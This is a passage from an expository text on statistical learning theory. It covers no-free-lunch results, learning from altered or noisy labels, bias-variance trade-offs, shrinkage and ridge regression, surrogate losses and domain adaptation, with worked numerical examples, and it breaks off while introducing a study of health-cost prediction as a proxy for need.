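The argument uses 2n equally likely inputs and every possible way of labeling them with 0 and 1. The learner sees n examples, which cover at most half of the inputs. Among the labelings that agree with the sample, exactly half assign 0 to any given unseen input and half assign 1. Averaged over these labelings, the learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs, or at least a quarter of all inputs. Since its average error over all labelings is at least 1/4, its expected error must be at least 1/4 on some labeling. This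 lower bound approaches 1/2 as the number of inputs grows relative to n.

Enlarging the hypothesis class does not help when there are infinitely many inputs. The class of all functions has no approximation error, but its VC dimension is infinite, so no sample size is enough. Every class with a finite VC dimension has a large approximation error for some distribution. If its approximation error were below 0.1 for every distribution, ERM with enough examples would come within about 0.1 of f* on all of them, which the theorem rules out for any learner. A bound that assumes nothing about the distribution therefore cannot limit the approximation error.

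David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer drew a broader conclusion from similar results in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with a person who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is perfect on one history, wrong once on three, wrong twice on three and wrong every time on one. If all histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of 1/2.

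Wolpert inferred that all learning algorithms are equivalent. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) illustrates this with two scientists who share a set of favourite algorithms. One uses cross-validation to choose the algorithm that does best, and the other to choose the one that does worst. Without assumptions about the world, we have no basis for preferring the first scientist's hypothesis.

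Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all situations as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past data would then carry no information about unseen cases. They also argue that the equivalence claim misdescribes algorithms such as ERM. ERM takes both data and a hypothesis class as inputs, so one can reasonably ask it to do as well as possible relative to the class it is given. By that standard, minimizing the training loss is justified and maximizing it is not. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) accepts this model-relative justification and adds that no class is justified in the absolute sense of working well in every situation.

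This reading seems right because it keeps the guarantee that ERM nearly matches the best line and bases the decision to use lines on knowledge about the problem. An analyst who knows that credit for work changes smoothly with progress can justify a class of smooth curves, but the theorem does not provide that knowledge.

### Changing every label

The best predictor in the class is the one that best predicts the recorded labels. To see what the bound implies about the goal, we can replace each label y with t(x, y), where t is any fixed function. The altered examples are still independent draws from a single distribution, which is all the derivation assumed, so Hoeffding's inequality, the union bound and the comparison between f̂ and f_F still apply. With a million predictors and 10,000 examples, the training and population error rates still differ by at most 0.030, and ERM is still within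 0.059 of the best in the class, but all these errors are now measured against the altered labels. The same holds for infinite classes, because changing the labels changes which predictions count as mistakes but not the number of ways the class can split a sample.

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 is an extreme case. A predictor's error rate on the swapped labels is 1 minus its error rate on the original ones, so the best predictor for the swapped labels is the worst for the originals. The same theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that ERM on the swapped labels returns a predictor whose error rate on the original labels is within 0.059 of the worst in the class.

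Milder alterations are more realistic. Suppose a job should pass if at least half of it is done (x ≥ 0.5), but the supervisor passes it only if x² ≥ 0.5, which means x ≥ 0.707. The altered label differs from the fair one exactly when x lies between 0.5 and 0.707. The learner chooses among thresholds, a class that contains both rules. With 95% confidence, any threshold that fits all of the supervisor's verdicts on 369 examples will agree with her on at least 99% of new jobs and disagree with the fair rule on between 19.7% and 21.7% of them. With more examples, the disagreement with the fair rule approaches 20.7%.

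A tighter bound can rule out the predictor people want. In the worked example's class of a million quadratics, that predictor, x, has an excess risk of 1/30, or about 0.033, on the supervisor's labels. With 10,000 examples, ERM's risk is only guaranteed to be within 0.100 of the best in the class, so it might still return x. With 100,000 examples, the guarantee shrinks to 0.032, so ERM will return something other than x in at least 95% of samples.

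Kearns and colleagues allow for this in their definitions. They distinguish the values that the modelled process can produce from the values the learner observes, which may be merely derived from the real ones, and they make no general assumption about how the two are related. But they measure the loss against the observed value. Their paper also covers a model in which an adversary generates a share of the examples and the learner must still come close to the original target. They prove that agnostic learning is at least as hard as this task, because an efficient agnostic learner for a class can be turned into an efficient learner for the model with the adversary. This holds if the VC dimension of the class grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the adversary's share is no larger than roughly the error allowed. A guarantee about the original target therefore requires a limit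 on how much the labels depart from it, and in the pass-or-fail example the supervisor changes about a fifth of the labels.

Some alterations invalidate the bound. If the supervisor grades on a curve, each label depends on the other jobs in the batch, so the examples are no longer independent. If she becomes stricter over the year, the examples come from different distributions. A supervisor who applies the same unfair rule to every job causes neither problem.

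## Bias, variance and the choice of which error to accept, since 1992

Generalization bounds are tighter for small hypothesis classes, but a small class may contain no good predictor. Choosing a class therefore means accepting more misspecification error to reduce estimation error, or the reverse. Regularization involves the same trade-off, because it adds a penalty or constraint that favours some predictors regardless of how they fit the sample. Machine-learning researchers usually describe this choice in terms of bias and variance, following *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992). Statisticians began deliberately accepting bias in exchange for lower variance in the 1950s, when they looked for better ways to estimate several averages at once.

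### Shrinking an average

Suppose a quantity has a true mean of 1, and an analyst estimates it with an average whose variance is 0.5. The average is right in expectation, so its expected squared error is 0.5. If she multiplies it by a factor c, the variance falls to 0.5c², but the estimate now misses by 1 − c on average. The expected squared error becomes

0.5c² + (1 − c)²

The expected squared error is lowest at c = 2/3, where variance contributes 0.22 and squared bias 0.11. The total, 0.33, is a third less than before, although the new estimate is too low on average.

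If an unbiased estimate of μ has variance σ², multiplying it by μ²/(μ² + σ²) minimizes the expected squared error. The economist Eric Rasmusen calls this the oracle estimator, because using it requires already knowing μ. When σ² is 0.5, the best factor is 2/3 if μ is 1, but if μ were 3, that factor would raise the expected squared error from 0.50 to 1.22.

With several means, the data can supply the missing information. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, considered an analyst who observes several independent normal variables and adds up the squared errors of her estimates. With three or more means, some other estimator has a lower expected total than the plain observations, whatever the true means are. In 1961 James and Stein gave an explicit one, which multiplies all k observations by the same factor:

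1 − (k − 2)σ²/Σyᵢ²

The sum Σyᵢ² shows how large the means are relative to the noise. Its expected value is Σμᵢ² + kσ², which is the denominator of the oracle factor for k means. With ten means that all equal 1 and a variance of 0.5, the James–Stein estimate has an expected squared error of about 0.38 per mean, compared with 0.33 for the oracle and 0.50 for the plain averages.

The guarantee applies only to the total error. If nine of the ten means are 0 and the tenth is 3, shrinking lowers the expected total from 5.0 to 3.7 but raises the expected error on the tenth mean from 0.5 to 1.4. The method is therefore a poor choice for someone who cares mainly about the tenth mean. Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) describe a wider family of estimators that shrink by a factor of this kind and also beat the plain observations in three or more dimensions.

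### Ridge regression

Least squares has a similar weakness when inputs rise and fall together. In the farm example, yield is 2 × fertilizer + 3 × soil quality, and farmers with better soil use more fertilizer. Suppose the four yields also contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst regresses yield on both inputs. Her two estimated effects are right on average, but their variances are 1 and 5, because four farms give little information for separating the effects of the two inputs.

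Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed adding a small number k to the diagonal of the matrix X′X before solving for the coefficients:

b = (X′X + kI)⁻¹X′y

This b minimizes the residual sum of squares plus k times the sum of the squared coefficients, so it favours small coefficients. Independently, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov had used the same kind of penalty to stabilize equations whose solutions change wildly with small errors in the data. For the four farms, with inputs measured from their means, the expected squared errors of the two coefficients add up as follows:

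| Penalty k | Total variance | Total squared bias | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 0.05 | 3.66 | 0.21 | 3.87 |
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 7.47 | 7.50 |

At k = 0.25 the total error is less than half that of least squares, but the estimates are now wrong on average. They average 2.34 for fertilizer and 1.85 for soil quality, while the true values are 2 and 3.

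Hoerl and Kennard proved that some k above zero always has a lower expected squared error than least squares. For small k, the squared bias grows in proportion to k², while the variance falls in proportion to k, so a small enough k always reduces the total error. Their theorem does not give the best k, which depends on the unknown coefficients, and Columbia Public Health's *Ridge Regression* notes that there is no consensus on how best to estimate it. Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, warn that a proposed k need not be admissible in Hoerl and Kennard's sense, meaning that it may not improve on least squares. For the four farms, any k above about 5.6 makes the total error worse.

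Hoerl and Kennard acknowledged that using a biased estimator "implies some prior bound on the regression vector". A ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior in which each coefficient has mean zero and variance σ²/k. An analyst who chooses k = 0.25 for the farms acts as if she believed, before seeing any yields, that both effects probably lie between about −4 and 4.

### Structural risk minimization

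Vapnik and Chervonenkis approached the trade-off through the theory of uniform convergence. In a 1974 book on pattern recognition, they proposed structural risk minimization, which arranges hypothesis classes in a nested sequence from small to large. For each class, the analyst adds the lowest training loss to a bound on the gap between training loss and population risk, then picks the class with the lowest sum. The bound rises with the capacity of the class, so it acts as a penalty on capacity.

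Suppose the classes in the worked example are 100 constants, 10,000 lines and a million quadratics, each including the best function of its kind. The labels are x² plus or minus 0.3, and the analyst restricts predictions to the range of the labels, so the squared loss is at most 2.56. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence for all three classes together, the penalties are 0.055, 0.068 and 0.078. Adding the training losses gives about 0.234 for constants, 0.163 for lines and 0.168 for quadratics, so the method selects a line. It switches to the quadratic only after about 35,000 examples, although the quadratic predicts new labels better from about 16 examples on. The switch comes late because the penalties are based on bounds that must hold for every distribution, which makes them loose.

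### The decomposition

Geman and colleagues studied regression under squared loss, where f*(x) is the average label. A learning algorithm returns a different predictor f̂ for each training sample. Let f̄(x) be its average prediction at x over all samples of a given size. At any input,

f̂ − f* = (f̂ − f̄) + (f̄ − f*)

Squaring this and averaging over training samples gives

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = (f̄ − f*)² + E[(f̂ − f̄)²]

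The cross term 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄) disappears because f̄ − f* does not depend on the sample and f̂ − f̄ averages to zero over samples. The term (f̄ − f*)² is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions over samples. The other term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Averaging over the inputs gives the expected excess risk, and adding the label noise gives the expected population risk.

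One of the methods they examined predicts the label at x by averaging the labels of its nearest neighbours. In the worked example, with 100 evenly spaced inputs and noise variance 0.09, the errors at x = 0.5 are:

| Neighbours averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.0018 | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.0078 |

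With a single neighbour, the prediction includes all the noise in one label. With all 100, it is the sample mean, about 1/3, for every x, but the average label at x = 0.5 is 0.25. Averaging 50 neighbours gives the lowest error at x = 0.5.

Geman and colleagues called the trade-off a kind of "uncertainty principle", a comparison they credited to Ulf Grenander's 1951 work. They also noted that with a small sample, a restricted model can have lower error than a flexible one even if it cannot represent the truth. In the worked example, the line has lower error than the quadratic when there are fewer than about 16 data points, because the quadratic's extra variance of 0.09/n then exceeds the line's squared bias of 1/180.

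Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) were pessimistic about neural networks. They accepted that flexible methods work well on some practical problems. At General Motors, an algorithm that partitions the data into cells had found settings that cut the scrap rate of a casting process by more than 75%. But they thought perception was much harder, because a system that starts without assumptions would need prohibitively many examples to reduce its variance. They argued that learning complex tasks is essentially impossible unless designers build suitable biases into the machine, and that finding those biases is the more fundamental problem.

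### How large a network should be

Two years later, Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, calculated how a network's size should grow with the data. He considered networks with a single layer of m nodes, d inputs and n training examples. Up to constant factors, his bound on the expected squared distance between the fitted network and f* is

C²/m + (md/n) ln n

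The term C²/m, from Barron's *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993), bounds the approximation error. The constant C measures how strongly f* oscillates. It is the average frequency in the Fourier transform of f*, weighted by the transform's magnitude. The other term bounds the estimation error and grows with the number of parameters, which is roughly md.

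Adding nodes lowers the approximation term and raises the estimation term. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = C√(n/(d ln n))

and the bound is then 2C√((d ln n)/n). With the constant factors set to 1, take C = 5, ten inputs and a million examples. The best size is about 425 nodes, where each term is 0.059 and the bound is 0.12. A network of 100 nodes has a bound of 0.26, nearly all of it approximation error, and one of 2,000 nodes has a bound of 0.29, nearly all of it estimation error.

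Apart from the logarithm, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size n for any number of inputs, so halving it takes a little over four times as many examples. If the analyst assumes only that the function has bounded second derivatives, the best possible rate with 20 inputs is n^(−1/6), and halving the error takes 64 times as many examples. However, C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Since C is usually unknown, Barron also analysed a method that penalizes complexity and chooses the number of nodes from the data. It achieves the same rate, and he noted that it is closely related to structural risk minimization.

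Barron's result is an upper bound for the network that exactly minimizes the training loss or its penalized version. It does not imply that a trained network's error must rise past the balancing size. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) points out that even the neural-network experiments of Geman and colleagues did not support their claim that variance increases with the number of hidden units. Geman and colleagues had reported more complicated results for handwritten digits and attributed them to incomplete convergence, since stopping training early can limit variance. In the 2018 paper's experiments, bias and variance both fell as networks became wider.

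The usual trade-off may also be absent for individual examples. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, found that in ensembles of deep classifiers, squared bias and variance are about equal on the examples the ensemble classifies correctly, so they are large or small together. The decomposition remains true in all these cases because it is an identity, but the experiments contradict the claim that making a model larger must raise its variance.

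### Two decompositions that are easy to confuse

Many authors treat bias as another name for approximation error, and variance as another name for estimation error. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, makes this identification explicitly. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the pairs as similar but not the same, and Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, work out the exact relation. Approximation error compares f* with f_F, the best predictor in the class. Bias compares f* with f̄, the average of the predictors that training returns, and this average can lie outside the class. For squared loss, in expectation over samples:

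bias = approximation error + [R(f̄) − R(f_F)]

variance = optimization error + [R(f̂_ERM) − R(f̄)]

Here "bias" means the squared bias averaged over inputs, and f̂_ERM is the exact minimizer of the training loss. The bracketed term R(f̄) − R(f_F) is the estimation bias. It is negative if averaging the learned predictor over training samples gives a predictor with lower risk than any member of the class.

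The coin from the discussion of Bayesian inference shows that the two decompositions can divide the same excess risk in opposite ways. The coin is fair, but the class contains only the forecasts 1/4 and 3/4 for the probability of heads. With an odd number of tosses, ERM with squared loss picks 3/4 if heads are in the majority and 1/4 otherwise, so it picks each forecast half the time. Both forecasts miss the true probability by 1/4 and have an excess risk of 1/16. The approximation error is therefore 1/16 and the estimation error is zero. But the average forecast is 1/2, so the bias is zero and the variance is 1/16.

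An analyst who measured high variance and no bias here might collect more tosses, but that would not help, because the error comes from the class. Brown and Ali found a less extreme case in an experiment with decision trees. The bias fell to zero after a depth of about six because a negative estimation bias offset the approximation error, which remained above zero. They conclude that bias is a flawed measure of a model's capacity.

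Brown and Ali note that the two decompositions give the same numbers for least squares with a linear model, because the average fit is the best line in the class. The comparison of the line and the quadratic therefore works with either decomposition. Adding a penalty makes the two differ, even for linear models. Ridge regression on the four farms has a squared bias of 1.43 in its coefficients at k = 0.25, although the class contains the true relation and so has no approximation error.

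The split into approximation and estimation error works for any loss. The bias–variance formula holds for squared loss and a family of related losses, but it does not hold in the same form for zero-one loss, which counts mistakes.

### When the wanted value differs from the recorded one

Both decompositions measure distance from f*, so reducing the sum of bias and variance may not help people who want something other than f*. Suppose the records in the shrinkage example average 1, but the value people want is 0.5. The plain average then has an expected squared error of 0.5 + 0.5² = 0.75. Multiplying it by 2/3 gives a variance of 0.22 and a mean of 0.67, which lowers the error to 0.25. If the wanted value is 1.5, the same multiplication raises the error from 0.75 to 0.92. Multiplying by 2/3 reduces the error whenever the wanted value is below 1.25.

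The same numbers arise in the worked example. Any quadratic is a straight line plus some multiple of the curve x² − x + 1/6, which has no linear trend. The multiple is 1 for the average label, x², and 0 for the wanted credit, x. With about 32 evenly spaced labels, least squares estimates this multiple with a variance of about 0.5. Using a line instead of a quadratic amounts to multiplying the estimate by 0. With about 16 labels, the variance is 1, so a factor of 0 and a factor of 1 give the same error against the labels, which is where the threshold of 16 comes from. With 32 labels, the expected squared errors of the multiple for four possible goals are:

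| Credit people want | Wanted multiple | Quadratic (factor 1) | Shrunken quadratic (factor 2/3) | Line (factor 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Halfway between x and x² | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x² | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| x³ | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 2.25 |

The labels are the same in every row, and a factor of 2/3 predicts new labels best. An analyst who tunes the penalty by cross-validation or Cp therefore aims at 2/3 whichever goal people have. That factor is right only if the supervisor records what people want. If the goal is x, the factor should be 0, and if the goal is x³, it should be 1.

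Regularization thus trades one kind of error for another, with both measured against the recorded labels. It brings a predictor closer to the goal only if the penalty favors predictors closer to the goal. Similarly, the appendix to *How to Shift Bias* notes that a learner's statistical bias is minimized by a strong built-in preference for the correct answer and maximized by a strong preference for an incorrect one.

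More data do not replace a reason to prefer one penalty over another. As the number of labels grows, the variance shrinks and the best factor for predicting labels approaches 1. If people want x, the error of the multiple then rises from 0.67 towards 1, because the fit increasingly follows labels that curve the wrong way. An analyst who knows from the employment contract that credit should be proportional to work can keep the factor at 0 however many labels arrive. Even then, the fitted line will lie about 1/6 below x at every input, because a penalty on curvature does not correct for the supervisor giving too little credit on average.

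## Wrong class or wrong target, since 2004

An analyst whose predictor misses the goal can try a richer hypothesis class or better labels. These fix different faults, so the one that works shows which fault she had. In the worked example, the supervisor's labels average x². The table gives the predictor's squared distance from the wanted credit with unlimited data, for three possible goals. "Corrected" labels equal the wanted credit on average.

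| Credit people want | Lines, recorded labels | Quadratics, recorded labels | Lines, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.0056 | 0 | 0.0056 |
| x | 0.0278 | 0.0333 | 0 |
| x³ | 0.0206 | 0.0095 | 0.0129 |

If people want x², only the class is wrong, and using quadratics removes the whole error. If they want x, only the target is wrong. Even minimizing over all functions would return x² and leave the target error of 1/30, while correcting the labels removes it without changing the class. If they want x³, both are wrong. Correcting the labels or enlarging the class alone removes only part of the error, and removing all of it takes corrected labels and a class that contains cubics.

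To use this test, the analyst must be able to measure the error against the goal, which specification tests cannot do.

### The linking inequality

If nobody can correct the labels, it is still useful to know how much harm they can do. Let R(f) be the population risk against the recorded labels, which is the proxy, and let G(f) be the risk against what people want. Suppose the two differ by at most Δ for every predictor in the class. Let f_F be the predictor in the class with the lowest proxy risk and g_F the one with the lowest goal risk. For any predictor f̂ in the class,

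G(f̂) ≤ R(f̂) + Δ

R(f̂) = R(f_F) + [R(f̂) − R(f_F)] ≤ R(g_F) + [R(f̂) − R(f_F)]

R(g_F) ≤ G(g_F) + Δ

The middle line holds because no predictor in the class has a lower proxy risk than f_F. Combining the three lines gives

G(f̂) − G(g_F) ≤ [R(f̂) − R(f_F)] + 2Δ

The shortfall on the goal is at most the shortfall on the proxy plus 2Δ. The proof of the finite-class bound uses the same argument, with training loss as the proxy for population risk and ε in place of Δ.

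In the pass-or-fail example, the supervisor passes jobs with x ≥ 0.707, while the fair rule passes those with x ≥ 0.5. They disagree on 20.7% of jobs, so a predictor's error rates under the two rules differ by at most Δ = 0.207. With a million predictors and 10,000 examples, the shortfall on the proxy is at most 0.059 with 95% confidence, and the shortfall on the goal is at most 0.059 + 2Δ = 0.059 + 0.414 = 0.473. Using a million examples reduces the first term to 0.006 but leaves the second at 0.414.

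The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the supervisor wrongly fails 10% of all jobs, and the class contains just two rules. One is the fair rule, and the other fails every job she fails plus another 10% of all jobs, which deserve to pass. Each rule disagrees with her on 10% of jobs, so ERM may return either, but the second is wrong on 20%, which is 2Δ.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because Δ must cover predictors that least squares would never choose. In the credit example, noise adds 0.09 to the proxy risk of every predictor, and subtracting this constant does not change their ranking. For predictions between 0 and 1, the remaining difference between proxy and goal risk runs from −0.13, for always predicting 0, to 0.20, for always predicting 1. The bound is therefore 2Δ = 0.40, but the best quadratic falls short of the goal by only 0.033.

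Learning theory bounds only the shortfall on the proxy. Finding Δ requires knowing how the proxy relates to the goal. Theorists know this for some problems and have used it to bound the shortfall on the goal as well.

### A convex loss that replaces a count of mistakes

In classification, designers often choose a proxy on purpose. They want few mistakes, but minimizing training mistakes directly is often computationally impractical, so learners minimize a more convenient loss, called a surrogate.

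The label y is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, and the sign of the predictor's score f(x) is its verdict. The margin, α = y·f(x), is positive when the verdict is right. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α). This loss is convex, so if the score is linear in its parameters, an algorithm can efficiently find the lowest average loss.

To see whether a low hinge loss implies few mistakes, consider an input where the label is a pass with probability 0.8. For a score a between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

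0.8(1 − a) + 0.2(1 + a) = 1 − 0.6a

The lowest expected loss is 0.4, at a = 1, and scores outside this range do worse. A score with the wrong sign has an expected loss of at least 1, which is 0.6 above the minimum. The wrong verdict raises the probability of a mistake from 0.2 to 0.8, also by 0.6. If the label is a pass with probability η, both differences become |2η − 1|. Averaging over all inputs shows that a predictor's excess error rate is never larger than its excess hinge loss, for any distribution.

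Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, extended this comparison to any nonnegative loss φ of the margin. They simplified and generalized results that Zhang had published in 2004. Their theorem states that

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate risk

where the function ψ depends on φ. For a convex loss that satisfies the condition described below, ψ(θ) is the least extra surrogate loss that a wrong verdict can cause at an input where the probabilities of the two labels differ by θ. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no larger ψ would be valid for all distributions. For three common losses, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 gives the following guarantees:

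| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Excess error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | θ | 0.01 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − α)² | θ² | 0.10 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |

The guarantees improve if few cases have a pass probability near 50%. If that probability is always below 25% or above 75%, a wrong verdict adds at least 0.5|2η − 1| to the truncated quadratic loss, and the 0.10 in the table falls to 0.02. Strictly convex losses such as the exponential can also converge faster as the sample grows, so the hinge loss is not always the better choice.

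Some convex losses give no guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if a score with the wrong sign always has a higher expected loss than the best score. They show that a convex loss has this property exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. One of their counterexamples, e^(−2α) for negative margins and e^(−α) for positive ones, is strictly convex and decreasing, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. If the label is a pass with probability 0.6, the expected loss rises in both directions from a score of zero, so the best score is exactly zero, which predicts neither label. Neither more data nor a richer class helps, even if every label is right. By the test above, this is target misspecification, and the remedy is a different loss.

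The theorem compares a predictor with the best of all functions, but a learner may be restricted to a smaller class. Suppose the supervisor passes a job with probability x² and the learner uses a linear score a + bx. This class contains the best possible classifier, which passes jobs with x ≥ 0.707. But the linear score with the lowest hinge loss is zero at x = 0.678, so it passes some jobs that the best classifier would fail. Even with unlimited data, its error rate is 0.12 percentage points above the best classifier's. Its excess hinge loss is 0.063, so the theorem bounds its excess error at 6.3 points.

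Recent work gives bounds for restricted classes directly. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops H-consistency bounds, where H is the hypothesis class, for classification with two or more labels. The earlier bounds are special cases. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) explains that such bounds relate the estimation error under the loss people care about to the estimation error under the surrogate. They include a term for the gap between the lowest average loss in the class and the average of the lowest losses the class can reach at each input separately. For the linear scores above, this gap is 0.063 under the hinge loss and zero for the count of mistakes. *Linear-Core Surrogates* also proposes a family of smooth surrogates with a linear guarantee like that of the hinge loss.

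All these results require the designers to know the formulas for both losses but nothing about the distribution. The guarantee covers only mistakes measured against the recorded verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are fair.

### Labels that flip at known rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied classification when each label flips at random with a probability that depends only on the true label. Suppose the supervisor fails 40% of the jobs that deserve to pass and passes 10% of those that deserve to fail. At inputs where 70% of jobs deserve to pass, she passes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45% of them. A learner with unlimited labels will therefore fail all of these jobs and be wrong about 70% of them.

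If the flip rates are known, one can replace the loss with a corrected loss that equals the loss on the true label on average. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a true pass becomes a fail and ρ₋ the probability that a true fail becomes a pass. For a prediction t, the corrected loss c must satisfy

(1 − ρ₊)·c(t, pass) + ρ₊·c(t, fail) = ℓ(t, pass)

ρ₋·c(t, pass) + (1 − ρ₋)·c(t, fail) = ℓ(t, fail)

Solving the two equations gives

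c(t, pass) = [(1 − ρ₋)·ℓ(t, pass) − ρ₊·ℓ(t, fail)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

and the same formula with the roles of pass and fail exchanged. For this supervisor and a loss of 1 per mistake, the corrected losses are:

| Prediction | She recorded a pass | She recorded a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Fail | 1.8 | −0.2 |

For a job that deserves to pass, predicting a pass has an average loss of 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0, and predicting a fail has an average loss of 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1, the same as with true labels. At the inputs where 70% of jobs deserve to pass, the average loss is now 0.3 for predicting a pass and 0.7 for predicting a fail, so the learner predicts a pass.

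The corrected risk equals the goal risk for every predictor, so Δ is zero and the usual bounds apply to the goal. But the corrected losses span a range of 2.6 instead of 1, so getting the same guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality takes about 6.8 times as many examples. The denominator approaches zero as the sum of the flip rates approaches 1, where the observed labels carry no information about the true labels.

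Natarajan and colleagues' other method weights the examples. For these flip rates, the best verdict is a pass wherever the supervisor passes more than 35% of jobs. A learner can reproduce this rule by weighting her passes 0.65 and her fails 0.35. Weighting also preserves the convexity of the hinge loss, which the correction formula destroys by subtracting one convex function from another. Natarajan and colleagues show that some methods already in use, such as weighted logistic regression, are noise-tolerant because they weight examples in this way. On a synthetic data set with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods reached more than 88% accuracy.

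Both methods require the analyst to know the flip rates. If she thinks the supervisor fails only 20% of deserving jobs when the true figure is 40%, she will set the cut-off at 45% recorded passes and pass jobs only where at least 70% deserve it. She cannot work out the flip rates from the labels alone, because a fair supervisor would also record 45% passes if 45% of jobs deserved to pass.

She also has to know that the flips do not depend on the input. The supervisor with the 0.707 threshold fails 41.4% of deserving jobs and passes no undeserving ones. Suppose the analyst enters exactly these rates. Between x = 0.5 and x = 0.707 every recorded label is a fail, so the corrected loss is 1 for predicting a pass and 0 for predicting a fail. ERM still returns the supervisor's threshold, which is wrong on 20.7% of jobs.

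### Training on one population for use on another

A spam filter trained on one group's email may work poorly for a new user whose mail is different. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error on the population of interest, the target, for a classifier trained on another population, the source. Leaving out sampling error, their bound for any predictor h in the class is

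target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in the class, between how often the two disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single predictor in the class achieves.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Let h* be the predictor that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most D, and their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

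Suppose the source jobs are spread evenly between 0% and 100% complete, and the target jobs between 20% and 100%. For a class of thresholds, D is 0.2. If the fair rule x ≥ 0.5 applies in both populations, λ is zero. For a fitted threshold with a source error of 0.01, the bound on the target error is then 0.21, but the actual target error is about 0.0125.

Estimating D requires no target labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier does little better than chance, the populations are similar for the purposes of the bound. In practice the estimate tends to be too low, because finding the best classifier is computationally hard.

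Estimating λ does require target labels. In the wrong-supervisor example, the recorded verdicts can be treated as the source and the fair verdicts as the target. The jobs are the same in both, so D is zero. No threshold can agree with both rules on the jobs between 0.5 and 0.707, so λ is 0.207. A learner that copies the supervisor has no source error and a target error of 0.207, so the bound holds with equality. The same inputs and recorded labels could have come from a fair supervisor, in which case λ would be zero. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately, "we would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place".

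With a small set of target labels, the learner can minimize a weighted average of target and source error, with weight w on the target. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this average differs from the target error by at most (1 − w)(D + λ) for every predictor. This bound is the Δ of the linking inequality, and their final bound includes 2Δ. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives another version for a classifier trained only on the source, which also doubles both the difference between the two labelling rules and the distance between the two populations.

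Ben-David and colleagues tried the weighted method on Amazon reviews of five types of product, with 1,600 labelled reviews of each. A linear classifier classified each review as positive or negative, and apparel was always the target. They assumed λ was negligible because a classifier that recognizes positive and negative words should work for any product. That seems reasonable for most words, but "quiet" is praise for a dishwasher and might be a complaint about a loudspeaker.

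The bound was too loose to predict error rates, since the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2 for books and DVDs. But the bound had roughly the same shape as the measured error, and the weights that minimized it also gave low error. The theory also predicts that, with figures close to those of the experiment, adding any number of source reviews makes the bound worse once the learner has about 3,130 labelled target reviews.

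### Health-care cost as a label for health need

Often nobody knows in advance how the recorded label relates to the goal, so someone has to measure both. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) for a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

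The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical spending next year from this year's insurance claims, and it does not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

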